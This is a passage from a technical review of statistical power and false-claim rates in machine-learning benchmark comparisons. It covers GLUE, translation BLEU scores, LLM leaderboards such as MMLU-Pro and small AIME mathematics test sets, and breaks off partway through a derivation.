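Language-processing benchmarks often have more test items than medical ones, but the leads reported on them can be just as small. In 2020, Card and colleagues made an early attempt to assess the statistical power of comparisons across a whole body of such papers. They estimated how large a gain had to be for each test set to detect it and compared this with the gains that papers claimed, but did not calculate the probability that each claim was false.

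Card and colleagues took most of their data from GLUE, a collection of language tasks that was then a standard benchmark. They chose 14 papers on models that scored at least as high on GLUE as BERT, a widely used Google model from 2018. The papers contained 119 accuracy comparisons. They counted 57 of these as claims of improvement, because the paper printed the new model's score in bold and claimed a new record in the text.

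### The smallest gain each test set could detect

The power of McNemar's test depends on the number of items, the true gain and how often the two models disagree. Card and colleagues used regression to predict the gain and the rate of disagreement. The expected gain depended on the task and fell by about a quarter of a point for each extra point of accuracy in the older model. The regression for gains explained 69% of their variation.

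To predict agreement, they obtained the answers that ten strong models had given on the GLUE test sets. They did not have the correct answers, but when two models disagree on a question with two possible labels, exactly one of them must be right. The fitted equation explained 97% of the variation:

$$\text{agreement} = 0.41 + 0.58 \times \text{lower accuracy} - 0.47 \times \text{gap}.$$

For the accuracies in the running classification example, the equation predicts disagreement on about 10% of items, close to the rate implied by the similarity of ImageNet models.

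MRPC, a task of deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases, has 1,725 test items, and the best model in May 2020 scored 92.0%. The equation predicts that a slightly better model would disagree with it on about 5.8% of items. The standard error of the difference between their scores is then $\sqrt{0.058/1725}$, or 0.58 points, and the minimum detectable effect is 2.8 times that, or 1.62 points.

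| Test set | Items | Detectable gain (points) | Average claimed gain | Predicted next gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| SST-2 (tone of film reviews) | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| MNLI (whether one sentence implies another) | 9,796 | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.12 |
| QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question) | 5,463 | 0.55 | 1.31 | 0.69 |

On MRPC and SST-2, the average claimed gain was far smaller than the test set could reliably detect. MNLI's test set looks large enough to detect its average claimed gain, but many of the claimed gains were over older, weaker models. The last column gives the gain that the regression predicts over the best model of May 2020. Of the eight GLUE test sets in the analysis and SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about short passages, only QNLI has a predicted gain large enough to detect reliably. Card and colleagues suggested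 that researchers consider no longer using MRPC and SST-2 to compare models.

### The power of 57 published claims

Most of the 14 papers reported no significance test on the test set, so Card and colleagues estimated what such a test would have found. They predicted the gain and agreement for each of the 57 claims from regressions refitted without that claim. Based on these predictions, 46% of the claims had at least 80% power. When they combined the predicted agreement with the gain each paper reported, about 51% of the claims were significant. Only 37% met both conditions.

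The 46% is probably too high, because the regression's estimate of a typical gain is based on published gains, and papers are more likely to report a gain when chance has enlarged it. The result also depends on how much the models are assumed to agree. When Card and colleagues compared the reported gains directly with the smallest detectable ones, 37% were large enough to detect under the regression's estimate of agreement. That share fell to 27% when they treated the models as tested on separate items, and rose to 78% under the most generous assumption about agreement.

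Card and colleagues could test power analysis better on SQuAD 2.0 because they knew how often its models agreed on both a validation set and the test set. They used the validation results to predict power, then checked the predictions against the test results. Of 143 submissions, 19 had improved enough on the validation set to predict at least 80% power, and 14 of these (74%, close to the predicted rate) were significantly better on the test set. Only three of the other 124 improved significantly. Power analysis therefore worked well when the researchers could measure agreement and gains on similar data, which they could not do for the GLUE papers.

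### How significant results exaggerate or reverse a gain

Low power distorts the results that reach significance. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, describe this distortion with two measures. The type M (magnitude) error is the average factor by which significant results overstate the true effect, and the type S (sign) error rate is the share of them that have the wrong sign.

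Suppose that a new model is truly 0.5 points better than an old one and that they disagree on 5% of items. On a test set of 1,800 items, about the size of MRPC or SST-2, this means a true lead of nine items, with about 90 discordant cases. The standard error of the lead is

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{0.05 - 0.005^2}{1800}} \approx 0.53 \text{ points}.$$

A two-sided test at the 5% level needs a lead of 1.96 standard errors, or 1.03 points. The observed lead therefore has to be at least twice the true one before it counts as significant. With $D$ for the true gain and $\Phi$ for the area under the normal curve to the left of a value, Gelman and Carlin's formula for power is

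$$\Phi\left(\frac{D}{s} - 1.96\right) + \Phi\left(-\frac{D}{s} - 1.96\right) \approx 0.156 + 0.002.$$

The larger term is the chance that the new model scores significantly better, and the smaller term is the chance that it scores significantly worse. Power is thus about 16%, and about 1% of significant results have the wrong sign. The average significant result shows a gap of 1.3 points, 2.6 times the true gain.

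The next table repeats the calculation for other true gains on the same 1,800 items. Its last column gives the chance that the worse model scores higher, whether or not the difference is significant.

| True gain | Power | Exaggeration in significant results | Significant results with the wrong sign | Worse model scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 5% | 12 times | 29% | 42% |
| 0.25 points | 8% | 5 times | 10% | 32% |
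| 0.5 points | 16% | 2.6 times | 1% | 17% |
| 1 point | 48% | 1.4 times | under 0.1% | 3% |
| 1.5 points | 81% | 1.1 times | under 0.1% | 0.2% |

As a rule of thumb, Gelman and Carlin suggest that significant results start to be seriously exaggerated when power falls below 50%, and often have the wrong sign when it falls below 10%. A significant gain on MRPC is therefore likely to be too large but unlikely to have the wrong sign, unless the true difference is tiny. Without a significance test, reversals are far more common. At a true gain of 0.5 points, the worse model scores higher on about one test set in six.

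All these figures require a value for the true gain. Gelman and Carlin say this value should come from outside the study, because using a lucky result as the true gain makes the study look better than it was. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that the two measures have limited use for designing studies or interpreting results. It recommends alternatives, including testing whether a gain exceeds some minimum worthwhile size and reporting the smallest observed effect that would be significant. That smallest effect is 1.03 points in the example. Calculating it requires no guess about the true gain, and it gives readers of a paper reporting a 0.6-point lead on 1,800 items most of the same warning.

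### Why low power does not mean that most claims are false

The power to detect a gain of a given size doesn't measure how many new methods have such a gain. If every new method were truly 0.5 points better than its rival, no claim of outperformance would be false, but the power to detect that gain on 1,800 items would still be only 16%.

The next table keeps that power fixed and varies the share of new methods that are truly 0.5 points better than their rivals. The rest are either 0.5 points worse or exactly equal. Each entry is the share of outperformance claims that are false, either when researchers claim every lead or when they claim only significant ones.

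| Truly better methods | Rest worse, any lead | Rest worse, significant lead | Rest equal, any lead | Rest equal, significant lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 0.1% | 6% | 2% |
| 50% | 17% | 1% | 38% | 14% |
| 20% | 45% | 4% | 71% | 39% |

At the same statistical power, the share of outperformance claims that are false ranges from nearly zero to 71%. It depends on how often new ideas work, how the ones that fail compare with competing methods, and whether researchers run a statistical test before making a claim.

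Power still matters when researchers claim only significant leads, as the formula from Ioannidis shows. Raising the power from 16% to 80% in the example would take about 15,700 test items. If half the methods were better and half exactly equal, this would cut the share of false claims among significant leads from 14% to 3%. *The N-Pact Factor*, a study of sample sizes in psychology journals, also disputes the common belief that power stops mattering once a result is significant. Among papers that claim any lead, the larger test set would cut the share only from 38% to 33%, because equal methods would still lead half the time. If the methods that weren't better were 0.5 points worse instead of equal, the larger test set would eliminate nearly all the false claims even without a significance test.

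A more direct calculation uses the p-values that Card and colleagues estimated for the 57 GLUE claims. The mean p-value was 0.22. If the p-values are two-sided, as is usual for McNemar's test, the probability of a false claim under a flat prior is about half the p-value, as in the running example, so about 11% of the claims would be expected to be false. At most 49% of the claims would have a probability of being false above the 5% cutoff, compared with 86% in medical classification and 53% in segmentation. This estimate relies on predicted rather than measured agreement between models, and it ignores variation between training runs. But it suggests that roughly nine in ten of the claims may have ranked the models correctly, even though fewer than half had adequate power.

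### Detecting a gain of one BLEU point

Translation papers usually compare systems by BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human reference. BLEU is calculated over the whole test set rather than averaged over sentences, so the formulas for accuracy and Dice scores do not apply.

Card and colleagues used a randomization test, which swaps the two systems' translations of randomly chosen sentences and recalculates the lead each time. To estimate the test's power, they measured how much swapping a single sentence changes the lead, using four pairs of English–German systems and test sets of 2,000 to 3,000 sentences. The swap made no difference for about 13% of sentences. The changes from the other swaps roughly followed a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavier tails than a normal curve.

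In their model, the width of this distribution is $b_0/n$ for a test set of $n$ sentences, with $b_0$ averaging 25.8. A Laplace distribution of width $b$ has variance $2b^2$, and the lead is half the sum of the individual changes. With $P_0 = 0.13$ for the share of sentences that change nothing, the standard error of the lead is therefore about

$$b_0\sqrt{\frac{1-P_0}{2n}} = 25.8\sqrt{\frac{0.87}{4000}} \approx 0.38 \text{ BLEU}$$

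for 2,000 sentences. A true gain of one BLEU point is 2.6 standard errors, which gives the 75% power that Card and colleagues report. This is slightly below the usual 80% standard, yet a system that is truly one point better would score lower on only about 0.4% of such test sets. For a true gain of 0.5 points, power drops to 26% and the chance of a reversal rises to 9%.

The estimate comes from one language pair, but later results fit it. *An Automatic Evaluation of the WMT22 General Machine Translation Task* (2022) tested the differences between entries in a yearly translation contest and found that every difference above 0.9 BLEU was significant. But such a threshold can't replace a significance test. In *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (2021), Marie, Fujita and Rubino replaced the last sentence of one system's translations with a single word repeated 10,000 times.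 The score fell by 6.8 points, but the difference was not significant because it came from one sentence.

### Fewer tests and more copied scores

Marie and colleagues read 769 translation papers published from 2010 to 2020 at the main language-processing conferences. The share that tested whether their score differences were statistically significant peaked at 65% in 2011 and fell sharply after 2016. *The Reality of Multi-Lingual Machine Translation* (2022) puts the share in the most recent of these years at under 30%. Testing may still be uncommon. *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements* (2024) examined 345 newer papers and found at least 40 that used bootstrap significance tests, but did not report a full count for all kinds of test.

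The decline in significance testing is not universal in machine learning. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviews studies of a technique that creates artificial examples of rare classes. The share of these studies without any significance test fell from 64% before 2010 to 17% since 2021. Many of the tests were weak, though. For example, 19 studies made several pairwise comparisons without correcting for how many they made.

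Nearly 40% of translation papers in 2019 and 2020 also copied their rivals' scores from earlier publications, according to Marie and colleagues. Copying rules out a paired test, because the rival's translations are not available. It can also create a false lead. When Marie and colleagues changed only how they split the text into words and normalized its punctuation, the BLEU score of the same Japanese–English translations rose from 25.5 to 27.8. That 2.3-point difference is about six times the standard error for 2,000 sentences, and a larger test set would not reduce the difference.

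In 2019 and 2020, 38 papers (17.4%) had all the problems the survey looked for. They relied on BLEU alone, ran no significance test, copied scores without a standard scoring tool, and compared systems that used different data. The power calculation and the probability of a false claim from sampling noise do not apply to such comparisons, and the true rate of false claims among them could be much higher.

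### When BLEU and human judges disagree

A claim that one system has a higher BLEU score can be true while people prefer the other system's translations. In *To Ship or Not to Ship* (2021), Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues compared scores with human ratings for 3,344 pairs of systems at Microsoft. BLEU ranked 74.6% of the pairs in the same order as the human raters, which rose to 83.4% among pairs whose BLEU difference was significant. But the human ratings also differed significantly for 27.4% of the pairs without a significant BLEU difference.

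The ratings are noisy too, so some disagreements come from systems that are about equally good. But in 203 pairs, the raters preferred one system by a statistically significant margin while the other had the higher BLEU score. The median BLEU difference in these pairs was 1.3 points. The test sets averaged about 1,000 sentences, for which Card and colleagues' model gives a standard error of 0.53 points, so sampling noise alone is unlikely to explain most of these reversals. BLEU probably measured something that the raters did not value.

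Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) found in *Tangled up in BLEU* that BLEU and human judges can disagree even when systems are several BLEU points apart. According to Kocmi and colleagues, human judges either saw no significant difference or preferred the lower-scoring system in about a quarter of the study's system pairs that were 3 to 5 points apart.

*Navigating the Metrics Maze* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) uses a larger collection of 6,530 system pairs to estimate how often people agree with a BLEU lead. It estimates agreement at about 65% for a lead of 1.06 points and about 80% for a lead of 2.34 points. The relationship between the systems matters at least as much. A two-point lead matched the human ranking about 90% of the time when one system was an improved version of the other, but only about 55% of the time when different teams had built them. A lead over another group's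 system is therefore much weaker evidence of better translation than the same lead over a paper's own baseline.

Having people rate systems' output avoids BLEU's faults but usually means a much smaller sample. Card and colleagues surveyed papers from a 2019 language-processing conference that compared systems this way. In 69% of the comparisons, the raters saw 100 items or fewer. In their simulations, the most common design, with three raters and 100 items, had adequate power only to detect differences of at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, unless ratings varied unusually little. Only 24% of the human evaluations in the survey reported a significance test.

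## Language-model leaderboards

A leaderboard ranks language models by their scores on shared sets of questions. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models, released each model's result on every question. Researchers can therefore count the discordant cases instead of predicting their number, as Card and colleagues did for most of GLUE.

Kotawala used these results to check whether the tests had enough questions to detect the gaps between models at 5% significance with 80% power. The check covered five small models from the leaderboard's first version, compared on four tests for a total of 40 pairs. It also covered the nine pairs of neighbours in the second version's top ten on MMLU-Pro, a test of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. The tests had too few questions for 11 of the 40 pairs and four of the nine. In a smaller check on newer commercial and open models, 1,350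 MMLU-Pro questions were too few for one of three neighbouring pairs, even though its models were 2.8 points apart.

### The resolution ratio

Let $\delta$ be the observed gap between two models and $\sigma_D^2$ the variance of the difference between their results on one question. For right-or-wrong questions, $\sigma_D^2$ is the share of discordant cases minus $\delta^2$. The number of questions needed to detect a gap of this size is

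$$N^* = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma_D^2}{\delta^2}.$$

Kotawala divides the actual number of questions by this figure to get the resolution ratio $q = N/N^*$, and calls a pair unresolved if $q$ is below 1.

The ratio $q$ is another way of writing the significance test. A gap of $z$ standard errors gives $q = (z/2.80)^2$. A pair is resolved only if its gap is at least 2.8 standard errors, whereas 1.96 is enough for significance. A gap that is just significant has a ratio of 0.49, so "resolved" is a much stricter standard than "significant".

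One pair on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a passage, falls between the two standards. Google's Gemma-7B scored 82.47% and Meta's Llama-3-8B scored 82.02% on 10,042 questions. Only Gemma was right on 295 questions and only Llama on 249, a difference of 46 questions, or 0.46 points. McNemar's statistic is

$$z = \frac{295 - 249}{\sqrt{295 + 249}} \approx 1.97,$$

which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.049. The exact version of the test gives 0.054. Detecting a true gap of 0.46 points with 80% power would take 20,255 questions, so the resolution ratio is about 0.5. Yet under a flat prior, the probability that Gemma's lead is false is only about 0.024.

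Kotawala says that an unresolved gap does not mean that the two models are equal or that a significant result is invalid. The ratio is more useful for planning. If the true gap were 0.46 points, a new set of 10,042 questions would give a significant result only about half the time.

### Paired and unpaired sample sizes

Miller published an unpaired formula, which gives the number of questions needed when two models answer separate samples. Across the 40 pairs, it required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired formula, with a range of 1.3 to 5.4. This ratio is close to $1/(1-\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' results. For the HellaSwag pair, which has a correlation of 0.81, the unpaired formula would require about 109,000 questions.

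Multiplying the answer from a sample-size calculator for separate samples by $1-\rho$ gives the number of shared questions needed only if that answer already includes the noise in both models' scores. Suppose the accuracies are 65% and 60% and the correlation $\rho$ is 0.30. The correct number of shared questions is 1,028. The Python library statsmodels gives 1,471 questions per model, and multiplying by 0.7 gives 1,030. But Kotawala reports that three other common sources (Cohen's 1988 textbook, the program G*Power and the R package pwr) give 736, which the same adjustment reduces to 515, about half the number needed.

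The figure of 736 questions is correct for comparing one model with a fixed target of 60%. Comparing two models on separate samples takes about 1,470 questions each, and the formula in pwr's function for two proportions gives this number. The error may therefore come less from the tools than Kotawala's comparison suggests, but it is easy to make the mistake of using a formula for a single score to compare two models. For the HellaSwag pair, such a formula would give about 10,100 questions, so a benchmark half the necessary size would look almost exactly large enough. Kotawala does not claim that published papers have made this mistake.

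### How many of the rankings are probably wrong

We can also use the discordant counts to estimate directly how many rankings are false. All seven pairs within two points of each other were unresolved, as were four of the ten pairs between two and five points apart. Every pair with a larger gap was resolved. Under a flat prior, the probability of a false claim ranges from 0.02 to 0.47 across the seven closest pairs, and these probabilities sum to about 1.2 expected false claims. The other 33 pairs add at most 0.3. We should therefore expect between one and two of the 40 rankings to be wrong, or 3% to 4%, even though 28% are unresolved.

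Correcting for the 40 comparisons roughly doubles the number of questions required and raises the number of unresolved comparisons from 11 to 14. It doesn't change how many rankings we should expect to be wrong.

Many of those 40 pairs are far apart, so comparing neighbours in a ranking is a harder test. The next table gives the results for the MMLU-Pro top ten. The last two columns account for the grouping of questions by subject.

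| Ranks | Lead (points) | Resolution ratio | Probability of a false claim | Ratio, grouped | Probability, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.18 | 7.1 | under 0.001 | 5.2 | under 0.001 |
| 2 and 3 | 1.73 | 15.5 | under 0.001 | 15.5 | under 0.001 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| 4 and 5 | 6.61 | 27.8 | under 0.001 | 0.88 | 0.004 |
| 5 and 6 | 1.88 | 2.1 | under 0.001 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
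| 6 and 7 | 0.08 | 0.004 | 0.43 | under 0.001 | 0.48 |
| 7 and 8 | 0.91 | 2.6 | under 0.001 | 2.6 | under 0.001 |
| 8 and 9 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.004 | 0.49 | 0.03 |
| 9 and 10 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.39 |

If the questions are independent, the probabilities that each ordering is wrong add up to about 0.8, so we should expect about one of the nine orderings to be wrong. Eighth place's lead over ninth is unresolved, although its p-value is 0.007. Third place's 0.1-point lead over fourth is better evidence of a real difference than ninth place's 0.22-point lead over tenth, because the third- and fourth-place models disagree on only 52 of the 12,032 questions.

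### Questions grouped by subject

A model may be better than its rival mainly in certain subjects, such as law or physics. Questions within a subject then need the same correction as slices from one patient's brain scan, and with about 859 questions per subject, even a tiny correlation matters. For the fourth- and fifth-ranked models, a correlation of 0.036 raised the number of questions required for their 6.6-point gap from 433 to 13,621, an increase of about 31 times.

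This correction raises the number of unresolved pairs from four to six of nine. With only 14 subjects, the correlations are uncertain, but the count was five or six in 99.9% of Kotawala's resamples of the subjects. Grouping questions at random left the count at four, splitting every subject in half gave five, and grouping questions by difficulty made all nine pairs unresolved. The difficulty result is hard to interpret, because one would not expect a new version of the test to draw new levels of difficulty at random.

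Four of nine is the better count if the claim is about new questions from the same 14 subjects in the same proportions, because differences between subjects then add no uncertainty. The count of six, which comes from grouping questions by subject, applies to a claim that the model would also lead on a new selection of subjects. Grouping raises the expected number of wrong orderings only from about 0.8 to 1.0.

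### Leaders that lose on many tasks

A leaderboard that averages many tasks can put a model first even if it loses on most of them. Oh (2026), in *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, examined ten such benchmarks, covering language, speech, images, video, tables and time series. For every pair among the top models, usually the top 20, Oh applied three checks to the one with the better average:

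- **Effect size:** its average lead must exceed 0.2 times the standard deviation of its lead across tasks.
- **Consistency:** it must win on more than 60% of tasks.
- **Stability:** reversing the ranking must require removing more than 20% of tasks.

Overall, the leader failed at least one check in 52% of about 1,700 comparisons. The rate was lower for the two language-model benchmarks, at 39% for a version of MMLU with 57 subjects and 44% for LiveBench. It reached 75% for one set of time-series forecasts.

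These rates don't estimate how many rankings are false, because a pair of models can fail the consistency check even when one has a truly higher average. Suppose a benchmark has 20 tasks and unlimited questions, and model A beats B by 10 points on eight tasks and loses by 2 points on the other twelve. A's average is certainly higher, by 2.8 points, but A wins only 40% of the tasks, so the pair fails the check. In the MMLU results, at least 14% of pairs failed a check even though a Wilcoxon test across subjects found a significant difference.

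A pair of models can also pass by chance. If two models are equally good and their differences across tasks are random, an effect size above 0.2 is more likely than not with eight tasks and occurs about one time in seven with 57. On benchmarks with fewer tasks, passing is therefore only weak evidence that the difference isn't noise.

Oh found that testing on 7 or 57 of the MMLU subjects made little difference to the failure rate. We would expect this if the models really have different strengths, because more questions or subjects would then improve the estimate of the average without making the leader win everywhere. The checks help someone choosing a model for chemistry tutoring, who needs to know whether the overall leader is also good at chemistry.

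### Randomness in the answers

A language model usually generates text partly at random, so it may solve a mathematics problem on one attempt and fail on the next, even without retraining. This variation is separate from the run-to-run variation discussed earlier. The image classifiers in the medical papers normally don't have it, since they give the same image the same label every time.

Wang splits the noise in a comparison into data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, and prediction noise, which comes from the answers a model happens to give. If each of two models answers each of $N$ questions $K$ times, the squared standard error of the lead is

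$$SE^2 = \frac{1}{N}\left(V_{\text{data}} + \frac{V_{\text{prediction}}}{K}\right).$$

When each model answers each question once, a paired test such as McNemar's accounts for noise from both the choice of questions and the randomness in the models' answers. Collecting more answers per question reduces only the noise from randomness in the answers. The spread of scores across repeated runs of the same test leaves out the noise from the choice of questions.

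Wang measured the standard errors from data noise and prediction noise for many pairs of models. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, data noise was typically less than half as large as prediction noise. In those cases, averaging enough answers to each question would cut the total standard error by at least 55%, as much as using five times as many questions. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 software repairs, Wang compared two training runs that started from the same model. Data noise was only about a sixth of prediction noise. One run led the other by 1.7 standard errors with one answer per question, and by 3.5 when Wang averaged the results of five successive saved versions.

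The next table shows how much this could help on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for models that solve about half of them.

| Method | Standard error of the gap | Gap needed for significance |
|---|---|---|
| Separate samples, one answer | 6 points | 11 points |
| Separate samples, averaged answers | 4 points | 8 points |
| Same questions, one answer | 4 points | 8 points |
| Same questions, averaged answers | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

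For readers who have only the two scores, Wang suggests estimating the standard error of one model's lead over another on the same questions as that of a single score, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. On MMLU-Pro, this works well for the fifth- and sixth-ranked models, which come from different families. The rule gives 0.44 points, and the true figure is 0.47. It overestimates the error for closely related models. For the top two, which are releases in the same series, it gives 0.41 points, but the true figure is 0.16.

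Averaging also changes what the claim is about. Suppose one model has a 60% chance of solving each problem and another has 90%. The second is better on a single attempt, but if each takes the most common of many answers, both will get nearly everything right. Wang recommends averaging for controlled experiments but warns against relying on it when the method being tested mainly makes a model's answers more alike.

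Sampling more answers to each problem makes up for a shortage of problems only up to a point. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) studies comparisons of how often models solve a problem in at least one of several attempts. With 1,000 problems and 256 answers to each, one test had only 21% power. Reaching 80% would take 8,000 problems.

### Re-tests on 30-question mathematics sets

Many claims about reasoning rest on far fewer questions. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) has two sets of 15 problems a year, so each of the 30 problems is worth 3.3 points. For models that solve about 30% of them, Wang's rule gives a standard error of 8.4 points. A one-problem lead then has a 35% probability of being false, and a lead must reach about 14 points to reduce this to 5%. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-training methods, says that a three-point gain from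 a single run is "usually noise".

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) re-tested many published models under uniform conditions, running each ten times on the AIME sets. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs on small test sets, but independent answers to 30 questions can't produce a standard deviation above about 9. The 15-point figure probably refers to the range between runs, since no standard deviation in their main results exceeds 9.0.

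The table shows their scores for a small model from the company DeepSeek and seven versions of it that other groups trained further by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 | 21.3 | 85.1 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 | 22.7 | 84.1 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 | 24.7 | 84.2 |
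| STILL-3 | 34.7 | 24.0 | 86.6 |
| II-Thought | 32.0 | 24.0 | 86.6 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 | 27.0 | 87.9 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 |

The Open-RS developers reported gains of 10 to 15 points on AIME and two other test sets, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement. They judged that only DeepScaleR had improved reliably across the benchmarks.

That verdict may be too harsh on some of the others. One of their charts compares the new models' average scores with the spread of the starting model's single runs, but an average of ten runs varies about a third as much as one run. Counting only the randomness in the answers, STILL-3's gain of 6.0 points on AIME 2024 is about 2.6 standard errors, and FastCuRL's gain of 7.6 points is about 3.7. Both models are probably better than the starting model on those 30 problems. It is less certain that they are better on other problems,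 and their gains on AIME 2025 were smaller, at 1.7 and 4.7 points.

DeepScaleR gained about 8 points on both sets. If data noise is half as large as prediction noise, the upper end of what Wang found on MATH500, this improvement has a less than 1% chance of being false. For the Open-RS models, the differences are too small and inconsistent to establish the order. The re-test shows that the reported gains were too large, but not that these models are worse than the one they started from.

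Gains from other kinds of training were more reliable. OpenThinker, which was trained on solutions written by a stronger model, scored 30.5 on AIME 2024, compared with 12.3 for its starting model, and 26.0 on AIME 2025, compared with 7.3. Both gains are more than 18 points, well beyond the noise in an average of ten runs.

Some gains disappeared on the newer problems. LIMR, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained by reinforcement learning, scored 30.7 on AIME 2024, compared with 20.7 for its starting model, but on AIME 2025 it scored 7.8, compared with 8.7. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret this pattern as overfitting. Memorization may also contribute, since *One Symptom, Three Levers* notes that some models can complete half of the AIME 2024 problem statements from memory. A test of sampling noise on the 2024 problems alone would not detect overfitting or memorization.

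Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation is All You Need*, found that 64 answers per question make scores on these sets fairly steady. When they repeated the whole test under identical conditions, the scores of four models changed by at most 1.4 points. But using a version of the AIME files that described the diagrams differently or left them out moved scores by up to 3.9 points. Extra answers don't remove this difference, so a new model and its rival have to be tested on exactly the same version.

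Copied or badly measured baseline scores also produce false gains. In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning. In most of them, the starting model's reported score was well below its score in official or standardized tests, often because of poor prompts or answer formats. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the correctly tested starting model. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) found that several well-known gains shrank or vanished once both models were tested with the same prompts, number of attempts and dataset version.

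Claims about individual problems are even less reliable than claims about averages. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared repeated runs of an unchanged model. They set it to always choose the most likely next word, which should make its answers repeatable. But between two passes over 200 MATH-500 problems, it appeared to learn 6 and forget 9, largely because the software processed requests in batches. They also gave the model 128 attempts at each AIME problem. It failed to solve 25 of them, but solved 7 of those 25 when they repeated the test. A researcher who had trained the model between the two tests might have reported those 7 as new abilities.

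*KACE* (2026), which presents a method for giving a model helpful context, reports its results more cautiously. The method beat every rival on AIME 2025, by 1.1 to 7.8 points. Against one rival, it did better on six problems and worse on none, which would give a two-sided p-value of 0.03 in a simple sign test. Because this was one of five comparisons on only 30 problems, the paper ranks the methods but claims no statistical significance.

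## What the estimates share and where they differ

The main estimates come from different literatures and count different things.

| Study | Comparisons | Test size | Typical lead | Noise counted | Criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christodoulou and colleagues | 43 medical classification papers | 500 images (median) | 1 point | Choice of images | Probability of a false claim above 5% | 86% |
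| Christodoulou and colleagues | 131 medical segmentation papers | 62 images (median) | 0.01 Dice | Choice of images | Probability of a false claim above 5% | 53% |
| Sanchez and colleagues | Simulated claims like these | Any size | 1 point | Choice of images and training seeds | Probability of a false claim above 5% | Above 5% at every size |
| Varoquaux and Cheplygina | 8 medical imaging contests | 120 to 6,000 images, where known | First place over the top-10% mark | Choice of images | Noise larger than the lead | 5 of 8 |
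| Card and colleagues | 57 claims on GLUE | 147 to 390,965 items | 0.4 to 3.9 points, depending on the task | Choice of items | Power under 80% | 54% |
| Kotawala | 40 pairs of small language models | Up to 10,042 questions | Over 5 points in 23 pairs | Choice of questions | Resolution ratio under 1 | 28% |
| Kotawala | 9 neighbouring pairs on MMLU-Pro | 12,032 questions | 0.9 points (median) | Choice of questions | Resolution ratio under 1 | 44% |

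In all of these literatures, many leads are no larger than a few standard errors. The percentages in the last column can't be compared, though, because the criteria differ in strictness. Most of them are cutoffs on the lead divided by its standard error. A lead avoids the 5% flag at 1.64 standard errors but counts as resolved only at 2.80. Card and colleagues also use the 2.80 cutoff, but they apply it to a predicted gain instead of the reported one.

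The estimates depend heavily on the cutoff. The table shows the result each criterion would give for a hypothetical literature in which the leads, measured in standard errors, follow the positive half of a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.

| Criterion | Lead below | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a false claim above 30% | 0.52 standard errors | 21% |
| Probability of a false claim above 5% | 1.64 standard errors | 59% |
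| Not significant in a two-sided test | 1.96 standard errors | 67% |
| Unresolved | 2.80 standard errors | 84% |

Under a flat prior, about 15% of the claims in this hypothetical literature would be false. A headline could accurately use any figure from 21% to 84%.

### From flagged papers to false claims

The two cutoffs that Christodoulou and colleagues published are enough to put limits on the expected share of false claims. Of the 43 classification papers, 6 had a probability of at most 5%, 12 had one between 5% and 30%, and 25 had one between 30% and the maximum of 50%. The average is lowest if every paper is at the bottom of its band and highest if every paper is at the top:

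$$\frac{6(0) + 12(0.05) + 25(0.30)}{43} \approx 0.19, \qquad \frac{6(0.05) + 12(0.30) + 25(0.50)}{43} \approx 0.38.$$

If the survey's model and its flat prior hold, between 8 and 16 of the 43 classification claims should be false, as should 12 to 30 of the 131 segmentation claims (9% to 23%). If the probabilities are spread evenly within each band, the average probability that a claim is false is about 28% for classification and 16% for segmentation.

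Christodoulou and colleagues take the papers with more than a 30% probability of a false claim as a sign that many new methods bring no benefit. In classification, their model implies 8 to 12 false claims among the 25 such papers, which is a lot, but it also implies that each of the 25 claims is more likely to be true than false.

The average probability of a false claim of outperformance is about 11% for the GLUE claims and 3% to 4% for Kotawala's 40 pairs. The average for the pairs is much lower mainly because so many of those models are far apart in performance.

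Researchers can also measure the share of false improvements directly if they have enough extra data to tell which of two models is really better. *BRIDGE* (2026) does this for updates to an existing model and presents a statistical gate for deciding whether to accept them. Without the gate, 7 of 31 accepted updates (23%) were false improvements. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 11% to 40%. In a larger analysis of 32 datasets, the gate accepted 587 updates, of which 9 (1.5%) were false. The rate without the gate was 20.5 percentage points higher, or about 22%.

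These measured rates are roughly similar to the calculated averages for medical papers. This is mildly reassuring, but an update to a working model is different from a published claim, and the agreement may be a coincidence.

### A prior centred on zero

To see what a more realistic prior than the flat one does, let $\theta$ be the true lead, $d$ the observed lead and $s$ its standard error. Suppose that true leads follow a bell curve around zero with standard deviation $\tau$. The posterior density is then proportional to

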